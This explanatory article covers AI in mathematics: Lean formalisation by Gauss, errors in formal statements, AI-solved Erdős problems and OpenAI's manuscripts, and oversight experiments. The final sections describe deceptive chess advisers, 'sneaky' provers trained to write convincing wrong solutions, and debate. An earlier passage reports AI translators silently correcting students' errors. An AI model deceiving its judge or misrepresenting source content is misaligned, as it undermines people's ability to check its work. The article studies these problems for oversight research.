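Working from the team's blueprint and code, Gauss expanded the code in five days from about 20,000 lines to 80,000, which a later clean-up reduced to 60,000. Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026) reports that the team had expected the rest to take another six months. Gauss then formalised the 24-dimensional proof in two weeks. The company's Auguste Poiroux told Scientific American (*What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work*) that Gauss received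 only the paper and produced about 120,000 lines. Math, Inc. gives a total of about 200,000 lines for both dimensions. EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* (2026) and de Moura give that figure for dimension 24 alone, probably by mistake.

Before announcing the result, the maintainers confirmed that Gauss had not changed their definitions and had used only Lean's standard axioms. They also looked for code that might interfere with Lean's checks and ran the proof through a separate checker. Hariharan and colleagues were still working out how closely Gauss had followed the blueprint when they wrote their paper.

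The code was correct but not what the team had wanted. Nobody doubted Viazovska's theorem, and the team had hoped to understand it better and build a library for later work. Gauss repeated itself, proved facts that mathlib already contained, wrote some proofs that were hundreds of lines long, and gave 4 = 2 + 2 its own proof. Hariharan and colleagues found that generating the proof was easier than cleaning it up.

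The two groups emphasised different contributions. Math, Inc. wrote that Gauss "automatically proved all remaining results" and called this "a historic achievement in autoformalization", while crediting the team's blueprint and definitions. Hariharan and colleagues stressed that Gauss had used the blueprint and definitions directly, and described the result as a collaboration. Their paper does not present only the mathematicians' view, since Poiroux is also an author. Hariharan was blunter in Scientific American: "It was our project; we put a lot of work into it". The team had set aside part of the project for a student's thesis. Poiroux said that Math, Inc. had been too small to improve Gauss and work on the project at the same time, but admitted that in the excitement "we didn't fully consider the consequences".

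It is unclear how much the human preparation helped Gauss with the eight-dimensional proof, because there is no comparison run without it. The 24-dimensional proof suggests that Gauss could formalize a proof without a human blueprint. But Gauss probably didn't start from scratch, since the 24-dimensional proof extended a codebase that already contained the definition of a packing and much of the theory both proofs need.

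### Seven people, with and without AI tools

Collins, Frieder and colleagues ran a controlled experiment between May and August 2025 to measure how much AI helps (*Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows*, 2026). Eight people completed it, but the researchers excluded one who had not recorded the problems separately. Of the remaining seven, three called themselves beginners in Lean and four advanced or expert. Most had studied mathematics at postgraduate level.

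Each participant received six problems with proofs in ordinary language and had to write both the statement and the proof in Lean. They did three problems in one week with only a text editor and Lean, and three in another week with any AI tools they liked. The two sets were matched for difficulty, and the order of the two weeks was random.

The problems ranged from solving 12*x* ≡ 9 (mod 15) to a result in topology, and some were much harder in Lean than on paper. Counting the ways to cover a 2 × 3 board with dominoes and single squares is easy, but describing the board in Lean is awkward. Nobody solved the geometry problem, with or without AI. Its proof places a point on a line to form a certain angle. The diagram makes it clear that such a point exists, but proving this in Lean takes a careful argument about continuity.

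Three experienced Lean users from the research team marked the answers, with one marker per problem. An answer counted as correct only if both the statement and the proof were right, a judgement that Collins and colleagues call inherently subjective. A few participants proved a different statement from the one they were given, or stated the problem correctly but didn't finish the proof.

Across 42 answers, access to AI raised the chance of a correct answer by 30 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10 to 50, *p* = 0.003). It had no clear effect on time per problem. The estimate was seven minutes longer, with an interval from 44 minutes shorter to 57 minutes longer.

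Six of the seven participants used more than one tool. Five wrote most of the Lean themselves and used AI to complete lines or find theorems. One, who had little experience, relied almost entirely on AI and got one of the three AI-assisted problems right. On that problem, this person spent an hour pasting code and error messages between Lean and two chatbots, and took about three times as long as the average participant. The seventh used nine tools during the study and, on the same problem, generated a full proof, deleted most of it and wrote a much simpler one largely unaided.

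Some of the gain may have come from better search rather than from AI writing proofs. One problem was Cauchy's mean value theorem, which has been in mathlib since 2019. The AI tools included search engines for finding such theorems, and one participant said a search engine was the main thing they missed in the week without tools.

The study has no AI-alone baseline, so it can show augmentation but not synergy. The researchers could have added one by giving the problems to the same tools and automatically returning Lean's error messages. The participant who relied almost entirely on AI came closest to such a baseline, but still chose the tools and decided when to stop.

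Collins and colleagues also caution that they tested few people, none of them expert mathematicians, and that telling participants they could use AI may have encouraged them to use it more than usual. The tools are also out of date, because the experiment took place before coding agents, which can run Lean and correct their own errors, became popular. Collins and colleagues see an advantage in this, because participants had to connect the tools by hand and the recordings show how they did it. The systems that have since proved theorems from the *Annals* would probably do far better on their own, leaving less for people to add.

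People may want to stay involved for other reasons. In a late 2025 survey by the same researchers, 18 of the 27 people who answered the question wanted to keep creative or strategic control while using AI, and four never wanted to use it.

### When Lean accepts the wrong theorem

Even when Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement may not mean what its author intended. In 1948 Paul Erdős and Ernst Straus conjectured that for every whole number *n* ≥ 2, the fraction 4/*n* is the sum of three fractions 1/*x*, 1/*y* and 1/*z*, where *x*, *y* and *z* are positive whole numbers. For example, 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. Someone might write this in Lean as

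`theorem erdos_straus (n : ℕ) (hn : 2 ≤ n) : ∃ x y z : ℕ, 0 < x ∧ 0 < y ∧ 0 < z ∧ 4 / n = 1 / x + 1 / y + 1 / z`

The statement looks right, but Lean rounds down to a whole number when it divides natural numbers. For every *n* above 4, the left-hand side is 0. Choosing *x* = *y* = *z* = 2 makes the right-hand side 0 + 0 + 0, so the equation holds. When *n* is 3 or 4, the left-hand side is 1, and 1, 2, 2 works. When *n* is 2, the left-hand side is 2, and 1, 1, 2 works. Lean will accept this as a complete proof, although it has nothing to do with the conjecture. To state the real problem, the author has to make Lean divide fractions instead of natural numbers.

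A faulty definition can be harder to spot because it may be in another file. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair to a theorem about random sequences. Each new term had to average zero given everything known before it, but an earlier definition also required each term to be known in advance. A number that is already known and averages zero must be zero, so the proof was valid but the theorem applied only to sequences of zeros.

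Extra axioms are another danger because they can assume the conclusion or contradict the other axioms, and anything follows from a contradiction. The Formal Conjectures team accepts only Lean's three standard axioms. It also uses tools such as SafeVerify and Comparator to catch submissions that keep a theorem's text but change the meaning of a symbol in it.

Some mismatches between a formal statement and the original problem are harmless. Boris Alexeev used the AI system Aristotle to solve an Erdős problem from a formal statement with an unintended extra assumption. The proof never used the assumption, so it also settled the original problem.

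### How often statements are wrong

Mismatches are common even in collections that researchers use to test AI. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found errors in about 40% of the formal statements in a popular set of competition problems. An audit of 100 statements in Formal Conjectures found at least 14 that did not match their source. Seven were still valid problems at least as hard as the original, four could not be proved as written, and three were weaker than intended. Only those three could give a system credit for proving too little.

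Careful experts make such mistakes too. Browning and colleagues wrote their 50 statements by hand, reviewed them in depth and then had AI models audit them. The audits exposed mistakes in 11 statements and showed that seven of the published theorems were false as printed because an assumption, usually a trivial one, was missing. The team fixed all of these before releasing the collection and knew of no further errors as of October 2026.

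AI translation is less reliable when the original proof is wrong. *LeanSide* (2026) tested a system that translates students' proofs step by step. Experts judged that it had translated 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (19%) unfaithfully. Often it had corrected a small slip, such as a missing operation on a matrix, although it was instructed to preserve the student's meaning. *FaithformBench* (2026) calls this silent correction. It is especially harmful when someone formalises a proof to check it, because the mistake disappears before Lean can detect it.

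AI can help find mismatches, but it is not yet reliable enough to replace a reviewer. The best model that Qiu and colleagues tested judged 83% of 197 cases correctly, whereas calling every case a mismatch would have scored 56%. They deliberately looked for faulty statements, so the 110 mismatches they collected do not give an error rate for ordinary projects. Another AI model supplied the reference answers, except in uncertain cases, which a person judged. The 83% therefore partly measures how often two models agree. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) found that AI audits catch most errors but raise many false alarms.

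Human reviewers can also misjudge whether a translation is faithful. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), a study of 227 textbook statements, most of the human reviewers accepted at least three translations that Lean could show to be unfaithful.

De Moura considers it the human's job to read the formal statement and confirm that it matches the intended meaning. The *Annals* audit suggests that people should not do this alone. Experts had missed the 11 mistakes but could confirm them once AI had pointed them out. False alarms took up the experts' time but did not introduce errors into correct statements, because a person checked each alarm before changing anything.

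## New mathematics with AI doing much of the proving

The sphere-packing theorems had human proofs before anyone translated them into Lean. During 2025 and 2026, AI systems also began to settle open questions. A new result involves at least four jobs: choosing the problem, finding the main idea, writing out the proof and checking it. "AI solved it" can describe different divisions of these jobs between humans and AI, and the human share shrank quickly.

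### From literature search to proof

In autumn 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues these problems on a website, called this a misinterpretation. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom lists a problem as open when he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had searched the literature and found solutions by human mathematicians that he had missed.

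On 30 November the company Harmonic announced that its system Aristotle had proved Erdős problem 124 in six hours, and a proof checker confirmed the result. But Aristotle had solved the easier of two versions. Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) reports Terence Tao's explanation that Erdős discussed the problem in three papers and left out an important assumption in two of them. The version without the assumption followed from a known result, which specialists had overlooked for years.

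Early in 2026 an AI model solved a problem posed as a conjecture in 2019 by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who had failed to prove it then and in several later attempts. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price obtained the solution from the model. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, Brian planned to write up the solution for a journal, possibly with further work based on the AI's ideas.

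Mathematicians also set up a test called First Proof to see whether language models could contribute to research. A February article in the Harvard Gazette (2026) divides research into three phases: finding a good question, developing a framework for attacking it, and solving it. The article described the first two as beyond AI's reach, so the test covered only the third. In June, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade answers to ten problems. *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026) reports that four AI systems between them earned a passing grade on seven.

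### With and without a person in charge

Google built systems for two arrangements. In one of them, Aletheia, which Google presented in February 2026, works on a problem by itself. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes a loop in which the program proposes a solution, checks it, corrects it and repeats until it reaches a conclusion it treats as reliable. Aletheia runs on Gemini Deep Think, a version of Google's language model that spends extra computing time on reasoning. It can also search the web to confirm that the theorems it cites exist, and use other software to check complicated expressions. The lectures credit Aletheia with mathematical papers generated entirely by AI.

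In this loop, the same system finds the argument and checks it. A language model checking its own proof, written in ordinary language, gives a much weaker guarantee than Lean's kernel, because the model may repeat the mistake it made when writing the proof. Training against itself may have left KataGo's weaknesses undetected in the same way.

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) presents the second system, a workspace where a mathematician directs several AI agents that search the literature, run computations, suggest ideas and attempt proofs. The agents can continue while the mathematician does something else, and the workspace keeps a record that includes failed hypotheses. It also helps the mathematician turn a vague aim into a more precise question. In early tests, it helped researchers solve open problems, find new directions and discover papers they had overlooked.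 This resembles freestyle chess with several engines, except that the mathematician can also change the goal.

A person can also direct AI systems and leave nearly all of the mathematics to them. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (March 2026) describes the human as a "verifier rather than creator" in work on a result about electrically charged particles. Gemini wrote the proof, and Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code turned it into about 10,000 lines of Lean. The mathematician also asked Gemini for advice during the translation but found it not very useful, since Claude Code could usually work out the next step itself.

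### Two counterexamples

A counterexample found in May 2026 persuaded many mathematicians that AI could do important research. The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. One good arrangement is a square grid. If five steps along the grid make one unit, a point well inside the grid has 12 others at distance 1: four straight along the grid lines, and eight that are three steps in one direction and four in the other. Each pair involves two points, so a large grid has about 6*n* such pairs. Other scales give more neighbours per point, but the number grows very slowly. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. In symbols, if *u*(*n*) is the largest possible number of pairs, then for every ε > 0,

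$$u(n) \le n^{1+\varepsilon} \quad \text{once } n \text{ is large enough}$$

Disproving this requires finding a fixed ε > 0 and arrangements of ever more points that exceed the bound. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had done so. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls the problem simple to explain and mathematically deep.

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard described what happened next in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), a post on his blog Xena. OpenAI had given several mathematicians early access to the argument, and they vouched for it when the company announced the result. Buzzard knew many of them and trusted a few. He says he first asked whether the counterexample was in Lean, and it was not (quoted in a forum thread by skybrian, 2026). Less than a week later, the Fields medallist Michael Freedman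 emailed him with news from Logical Intelligence, an AI company where Freedman is chief science officer. The proof is 18 pages long, but the Lean version runs to 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The Lean version is so much longer mainly because the paper could cite a deep theorem that Lean's library did not contain.

The second counterexample was much easier to check. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps whose coordinates are polynomials, such as

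$$F(x, y) = (x,\; y + x^2)$$

The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks areas or volumes near each point. For *F*, the determinant is 1 everywhere, and *F* has a polynomial inverse, (*x*, *y* − *x*²). The conjecture was that every map whose determinant is a nonzero constant has such an inverse. A map with such a determinant that sends two different points to the same point would refute it, because no inverse could send that point back to both. Given a formula for the map, this can be checked by calculation.

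Levent Alpöge posted a formula for a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture on 19 July, during the World Cup final. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* reports that he thanked a friend, Akhil, for asking about the problem and credited Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 with the work. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that other people had verified the counterexample by the time Buzzard woke up in London the next morning. They could rely on it without the experts in number theory or vast amount of Lean code that the unit distance proof had needed.

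OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August, attributes the mathematical arguments to the company's model. OpenAI staff helped to prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs in Lean, and the company takes responsibility for their correctness.

### Unaided AI on a fixed budget

Announcements of successes do not show how often the same systems fail. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore built a test that gives every model the same problems and budget. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the Erdős problems still open in August 2026, looking for the most difficult and interesting. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five problems of this calibre. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of computing, 72 hours of working time, and no internet access or human help. It had to deliver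 a complete proof or disproof in Lean.

Epoch AI published the first results in September. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%). GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Epoch AI also gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, which do not count towards its score. Across all attempts it solved five:

| Erdős problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of a successful attempt |
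|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 is about sets of *n* positive whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The powers of two, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, have this property. So does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, and Astra disproved this.

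All the attempts together cost over $220,000, but the cheapest successful attempt at each of the five problems adds up to less than $1,600, so nearly all the money went on failures and repeats. Someone who could tell in advance which problems Astra could solve would have saved most of it, even if they couldn't find any of the proofs. Researchers could test whether mathematicians have this skill by asking them, before a run, to rank the problems by how likely Astra is to solve them.

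The 3% figure is for particular models working on a small budget and required to write their proofs in Lean, which can take far more work than finding them. It was also soon out of date. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions by 29 October. That count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, but many came from a single release by OpenAI.

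### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation in which the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI says each result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each family settles or advances one problem, the model made progress on roughly 9% of the problems. This rate isn't comparable with Epoch AI's 3%, because the problems differed and the model didn't have to write its proofs in Lean.

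By OpenAI's account, people contributed little to most of the proofs. The company said nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) quotes part of the prompt, which told the model that even if a problem was open, "the intention is that you should resolve it". Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that people should treat the single-prompt claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results.

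About 42% of the main results have proofs in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) gives a lower figure, 127 of the 372 problems, or 34%. The gap may come from proofs OpenAI added after the release or from a different way of counting. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data and acknowledges that some results without Lean proofs could contain errors. It promised to correct any errors quickly and keep the earlier versions public.

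The first corrections came within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others, in some cases repairing a proof or changing what the manuscript claimed. None of the withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof, according to thezvi. OpenAI said an internal audit found the problems, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae credits outside experts.

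Experts had not read all 722 manuscripts, so the three withdrawals do not show that the error rate is low. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch for *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that he expected more errors to emerge. He also thought OpenAI should have first released the manuscripts that had Lean proofs. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to have errors, possibly serious ones. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in or near his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one of those had a Lean proof.

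The most celebrated result concerns the Riemann zeta function. The Riemann Hypothesis says that all its non-trivial zeros have real part ½. Earlier results excluded zeros only from a region that becomes thinner higher up the complex plane. One of OpenAI's manuscripts claims that no zero has a real part above 7/8, and another gives the weaker bound 11/12. The mathematician Alexander Dunn said in October that he believed the 11/12 argument was correct, though he and others were still reviewing it. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) adds that the work drew on techniques developed by Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł. OpenAI departed from its standard procedure for this problem, and people edited the 11/12 manuscript to make it easier to read.

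In November, Alpöge released a Lean proof of the full hypothesis, which implies both bounds. This doesn't settle whether OpenAI's two manuscripts are valid, because their arguments could be faulty even though the bounds are true.

A Lean proof also helps readers less if it does not match the accompanying paper. In September the same model had produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, along with Lean code. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later showed that the code does not match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says the model may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). If the code does contain a solution, the theorem is true, but Lean has not checked the argument in the paper.

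Many manuscripts are also hard to follow. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University writes that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". The quality varies, though, and Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, found that the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work.

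At the end of October, OpenAI claimed an even larger result. It said its model had shown that Yang–Mills theory, part of the framework of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. A committee of five physicists is withholding the 1,147-page argument until it is convinced the proof is correct, so outside mathematicians cannot yet check the claim.

### What is left for mathematicians

The table summarises how people and machines divided the four jobs.

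| Case | Problem | Main idea | Written proof | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI co-mathematician | Mathematician | Mathematician and agents | Mathematician and agents | Mathematician and agents |
| Charged-particle result | Mathematician | Gemini | Gemini, then Claude Code in Lean | Mathematician and Lean |
| Unit distance | Erdős | OpenAI's model | OpenAI's model | Invited mathematicians, later Lean |
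| Jacobian conjecture | Earlier mathematicians; a friend raised it | Claude Fable 5 | A formula from Claude Fable 5 | Other people, by the next morning |
| October release | OpenAI, perhaps with its model | OpenAI's model | OpenAI's model | Lean for some; outside experts have begun on the rest |

In the last four cases, people had little or no part in finding the proof. This supports the view that mathematicians will move towards choosing questions and explaining results. In an open letter, 28 Fields medallists argue that these activities are central to mathematics anyway. They warn that companies that use open problems to test their models may shut down lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 other mathematicians have signed the letter. According to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*, the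 independent group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the October release called the release the beginning of human understanding of the work. The group also said that it did not endorse testing closed models on research problems.

In *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, Schneier gives another reason to expect a continuing human role. He argues that AI's results are mostly counterexamples or new applications of known techniques, which leaves people to develop new techniques. The zeta result partly fits this pattern, since it builds on methods from Dunn and Radziwiłł. But human mathematicians also build on earlier methods, and it will take years of study to establish how much in the October manuscripts is new.

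Such a shift would be awkward for a profession that rewards proving theorems. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis complains that the best jobs go to the people who prove the hardest theorems, while definitions earn no credit and writing explanations hurts a career. If machines prove most theorems, mathematicians will have to start rewarding definitions and explanations.

Others doubt that people will keep even these roles. In February the consensus behind First Proof was that AI could not pose good questions. By October several mathematicians suspected that OpenAI's model had posed some of its own problems, because the questions were so specialised or contradicted what experts believed. OpenAI did not reply when Scientific American asked, so this is unconfirmed. AI has also begun to explain results. thezvi links to simple, illustrated AI-produced explanations of the October results,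 though making a theorem's statement accessible is much easier than making a hundred-page proof understandable.

AI is also improving so quickly that any fixed division of labour is hard to predict, and a prediction based on what AI could not do in the spring of 2026 would have failed by the autumn. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, estimates that AI went from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of a top researcher during 2026, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*.

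Most mathematicians were still doing their own research at that point. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, but only 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. Part of the rise may have come from authors being more open about using AI, and some may still not mention it. People also still attempt the hardest problems themselves. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann Hypothesis without AI, and other mathematicians are still working through it.

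### Does a mathematician improve on the AI alone?

None of the evidence above compares a mathematician working with an AI to the same AI working alone, so it cannot show synergy on open problems. Epoch AI tested the AI alone, and the co-mathematician's successes come from people and agents working together on other problems. The Equational Theories Project comes closest to this comparison, since its participants settled about 1,000 implications that automated methods had not, but most of its questions were far easier than an Erdős problem.

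Epoch AI's test could be extended to compare human-AI teams with the AI alone. Mathematicians would work with the same model and computing budget on the same 68 conjectures, except those that already have published solutions. Lean would check every proof, as it does for the AI alone. Few problems get solved, so a real difference would be hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose the AI alone solves two and the team solves those two and some others. The team would need six extra solutions before chance became an unlikely explanation, since if neither were better, all six differences would favour the same side only about 3% of the time (2 × ½⁶ ≈ 0.03).

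The mathematician's time costs money too, and a few days of it could easily exceed $300 per problem. A fair comparison would therefore include a second run in which the AI works alone with a budget equal to the combined cost of the computing and the mathematician. Astra's extra attempts suggest that this baseline would be hard to beat, because more spending raised its total from two solutions to five without any new human ideas.

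This test would measure only the contribution to proving. To compare how well people and AI choose questions, researchers could ask specialists to rate problems without telling them whether a person or an AI had posed each one. To compare explanations, they could give readers an account of the same proof written by either a person or an AI, then ask them to apply the proof's method to a new problem.

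## Experiments in which a weaker judge relies on stronger advisers

People can often recognise a good solution that they could not have found. Lean's kernel can check formal proofs, but the judge of a chess move, an ordinary-language proof or a piece of code may be a person or program weaker than the adviser. The adviser may also be wrong or give bad advice on purpose. Games and mathematics suit experiments on this problem because researchers can count how often the judge was right, using an engine to rate the moves a player accepted or choosing maths problems with known answers.

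### Deception Chess

*Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a chess game in which a weak player, Alex, took advice from three stronger ones. Zane advised honestly and the other two wanted Alex to lose, but Alex did not know which adviser was honest. Zane very roughly put Alex's rating at 800 to 900 and the advisers' at 1500 to 1600. Alex played against a version of the program Komodo that Zane rated at 1200 to 1300. The moves and discussion had to fit into three hours.

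Alex won. By the Elo formula, a player rated 850 is expected to score about 0.09 points per game against one rated 1250, so the advice probably helped. Alex said the advisers suggested many moves he recognised as good but would not have considered. But Komodo played worse than expected, and one of the deceivers had been giving good advice to build trust, planning a betrayal he never had time to carry out.

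Alex did not work out who was honest, and gave one of the deceivers a 70% chance of being honest. He had tried to judge moves instead of people, and avoided positions that looked risky. At move 30, Zane suggested a pawn move that led to a simple winning endgame, but everyone distrusted it and Alex cautiously played something else.

The honest adviser also made mistakes. At move 21 Zane recommended moving the queen to d5. One deceiver privately agreed that this was the best move, so he argued against it by making up a risk that the queen would be trapped. An engine later showed that the risk was real, and the lie had saved Alex from a possibly decisive blunder.

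In a second game, a beginner with three advisers rated about 1900, two of them again deceivers, lost to a weaker version of Komodo. He misread chess notation and ran short of time. Late in the game, a deceiver told him to capture a rook. The honest adviser called this a horrible blunder, but the player captured at once and lost his queen. Afterwards he correctly named both deceivers, whereas the player in the first game had misjudged his advisers and still won. The beginner could follow only a move or two of any line, so the honest adviser had to argue from general principles, which the deceivers could do just as easily.

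Zane later wrote that he organised only two games, which is far too few to estimate how often a player can resist bad advice. Testing single positions would provide data much faster. A weak player could choose between a good move and a bad one after a strong adviser had argued for each, and researchers could compare how often the player chose the good move with the 50% expected from guessing.

### Training a model to write solutions that others can check

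A developer can train the adviser to be easier to judge instead of training the judge. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with school maths problems, building on a 2021 proposal by Anil and colleagues. They had found that rewarding a model only for right answers helped it solve more problems but made its solutions long and hard to follow. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution got worse at telling whether it was correct.

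Their remedy trains two models in turn. The prover writes solutions, and a much smaller verifier scores how likely each one is to be correct. Each round has these steps:

1. The verifier trains on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to problems with known answers.
2. The prover writes solutions to a separate set of problems. Its instructions tell it either to be helpful or to be "sneaky", which means writing a wrong solution that looks right.
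3. The prover receives a reward that depends on the verifier's score and on whether the solution fits its role.
4. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and restart both models from their original state.

In the version that worked best, the reward for a solution was

$$R = \begin{cases} +V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

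Here *V*′ is the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for the prover's attempts at the same problem in the same role. A helpful prover therefore does best by writing a correct solution that convinces the verifier, while a sneaky prover does best by writing a wrong solution that convinces it.

Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. Provers that the researchers trained separately to attack it needed more and more training to succeed. The method worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. Training became unstable with a ten-thousandth, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust.

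Kirchner and colleagues then asked 75 people to judge solutions, again with 45 seconds for each, and collected 15,983 judgements. People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as its training progressed. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and the prover solved many more problems. The researchers also report that people became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors. This evidence is much weaker because it comes from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results.

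The human test measures how well people judge under time pressure. Most adults could solve a school maths problem with more time, so the test doesn't show that the method would help someone who could never have found the answer. The training also requires problems with known answers, and Kirchner and colleagues did not test whether the benefit carries over to problems without known answers.

Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the prover trained to be checkable got about 60% of problems right, compared with 80% for the one trained only to be correct. They suspected that accuracy fell because one text had to serve as both the model's working and its explanation. They therefore trained a solver only for accuracy and a second model, the translator, to rewrite each solution for the verifier without changing the answer. On 1,024 test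 problems, the solver scored 57.0% and the translated solutions 56.9%. Their own version of the original method scored 22.3%, but they note that it had no separate space for working, which may explain part of the gap.

Kim and Lee did not test whether people find the translations easier to check. A faithful translator also keeps the solver's wrong answers, which made up 43% of all answers in this study, so the verifier still has to reject them.

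Both papers prove that, under ideal conditions, such a game leads to a verifier that never accepts a wrong solution. In practice, researchers can test only some of the possible attacks, and a verifier that withstands those may still fail against a new one, as KataGo did. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) adds that the classical theory assumes a verifier that carries out every check exactly, but a person may get even a prescribed check wrong.

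### Two advisers who check each other

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018. In a debate, two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers before a weaker judge. Each wins by convincing the judge, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. Ideally, the judge has to check only the step the systems disagree on.

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are up to 1,000, and the judge can only add and multiply. One adviser says 168, which is right, and the other says 169. The judge asks the second adviser to split the total, and the adviser claims 95 primes up to 500 and 74 from 501 to 1,000. Because 169 is wrong, at least one part must be wrong however the adviser splits it. The first adviser accepts the 95 but says the upper half contains only 73. The second splits the 74 into 38 and 36, the first disputes the 38, and so on.

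Ten splits narrow the range from 1,000 numbers to one. The advisers disagree only about 667, which the second adviser counted as prime. The first adviser says it equals 23 × 29, and the judge multiplies to confirm this. The judge has checked ten additions and one multiplication without counting any primes.

The method works here because every wrong total contains a wrong part, which the honest adviser can find. The method suits chess less well. Two advisers can argue about a single line of play instead of every possible continuation, but unless the line ends in checkmate or an obvious gain, the judge still has to evaluate the final position. The beginner in the second Deception Chess game could not do this.

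### Tests with human judges

Early debate experiments mostly used reading tests. Debate helped when only the advisers could see the text, but results were mixed when the judge had the same information. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements, one true and one false, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Participants chose a statement before and after reading the debate. In a comparison condition, a single adviser argued for either the true or the false statement.

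| Set-up | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, judges who later discussed it | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, weighted vote of several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

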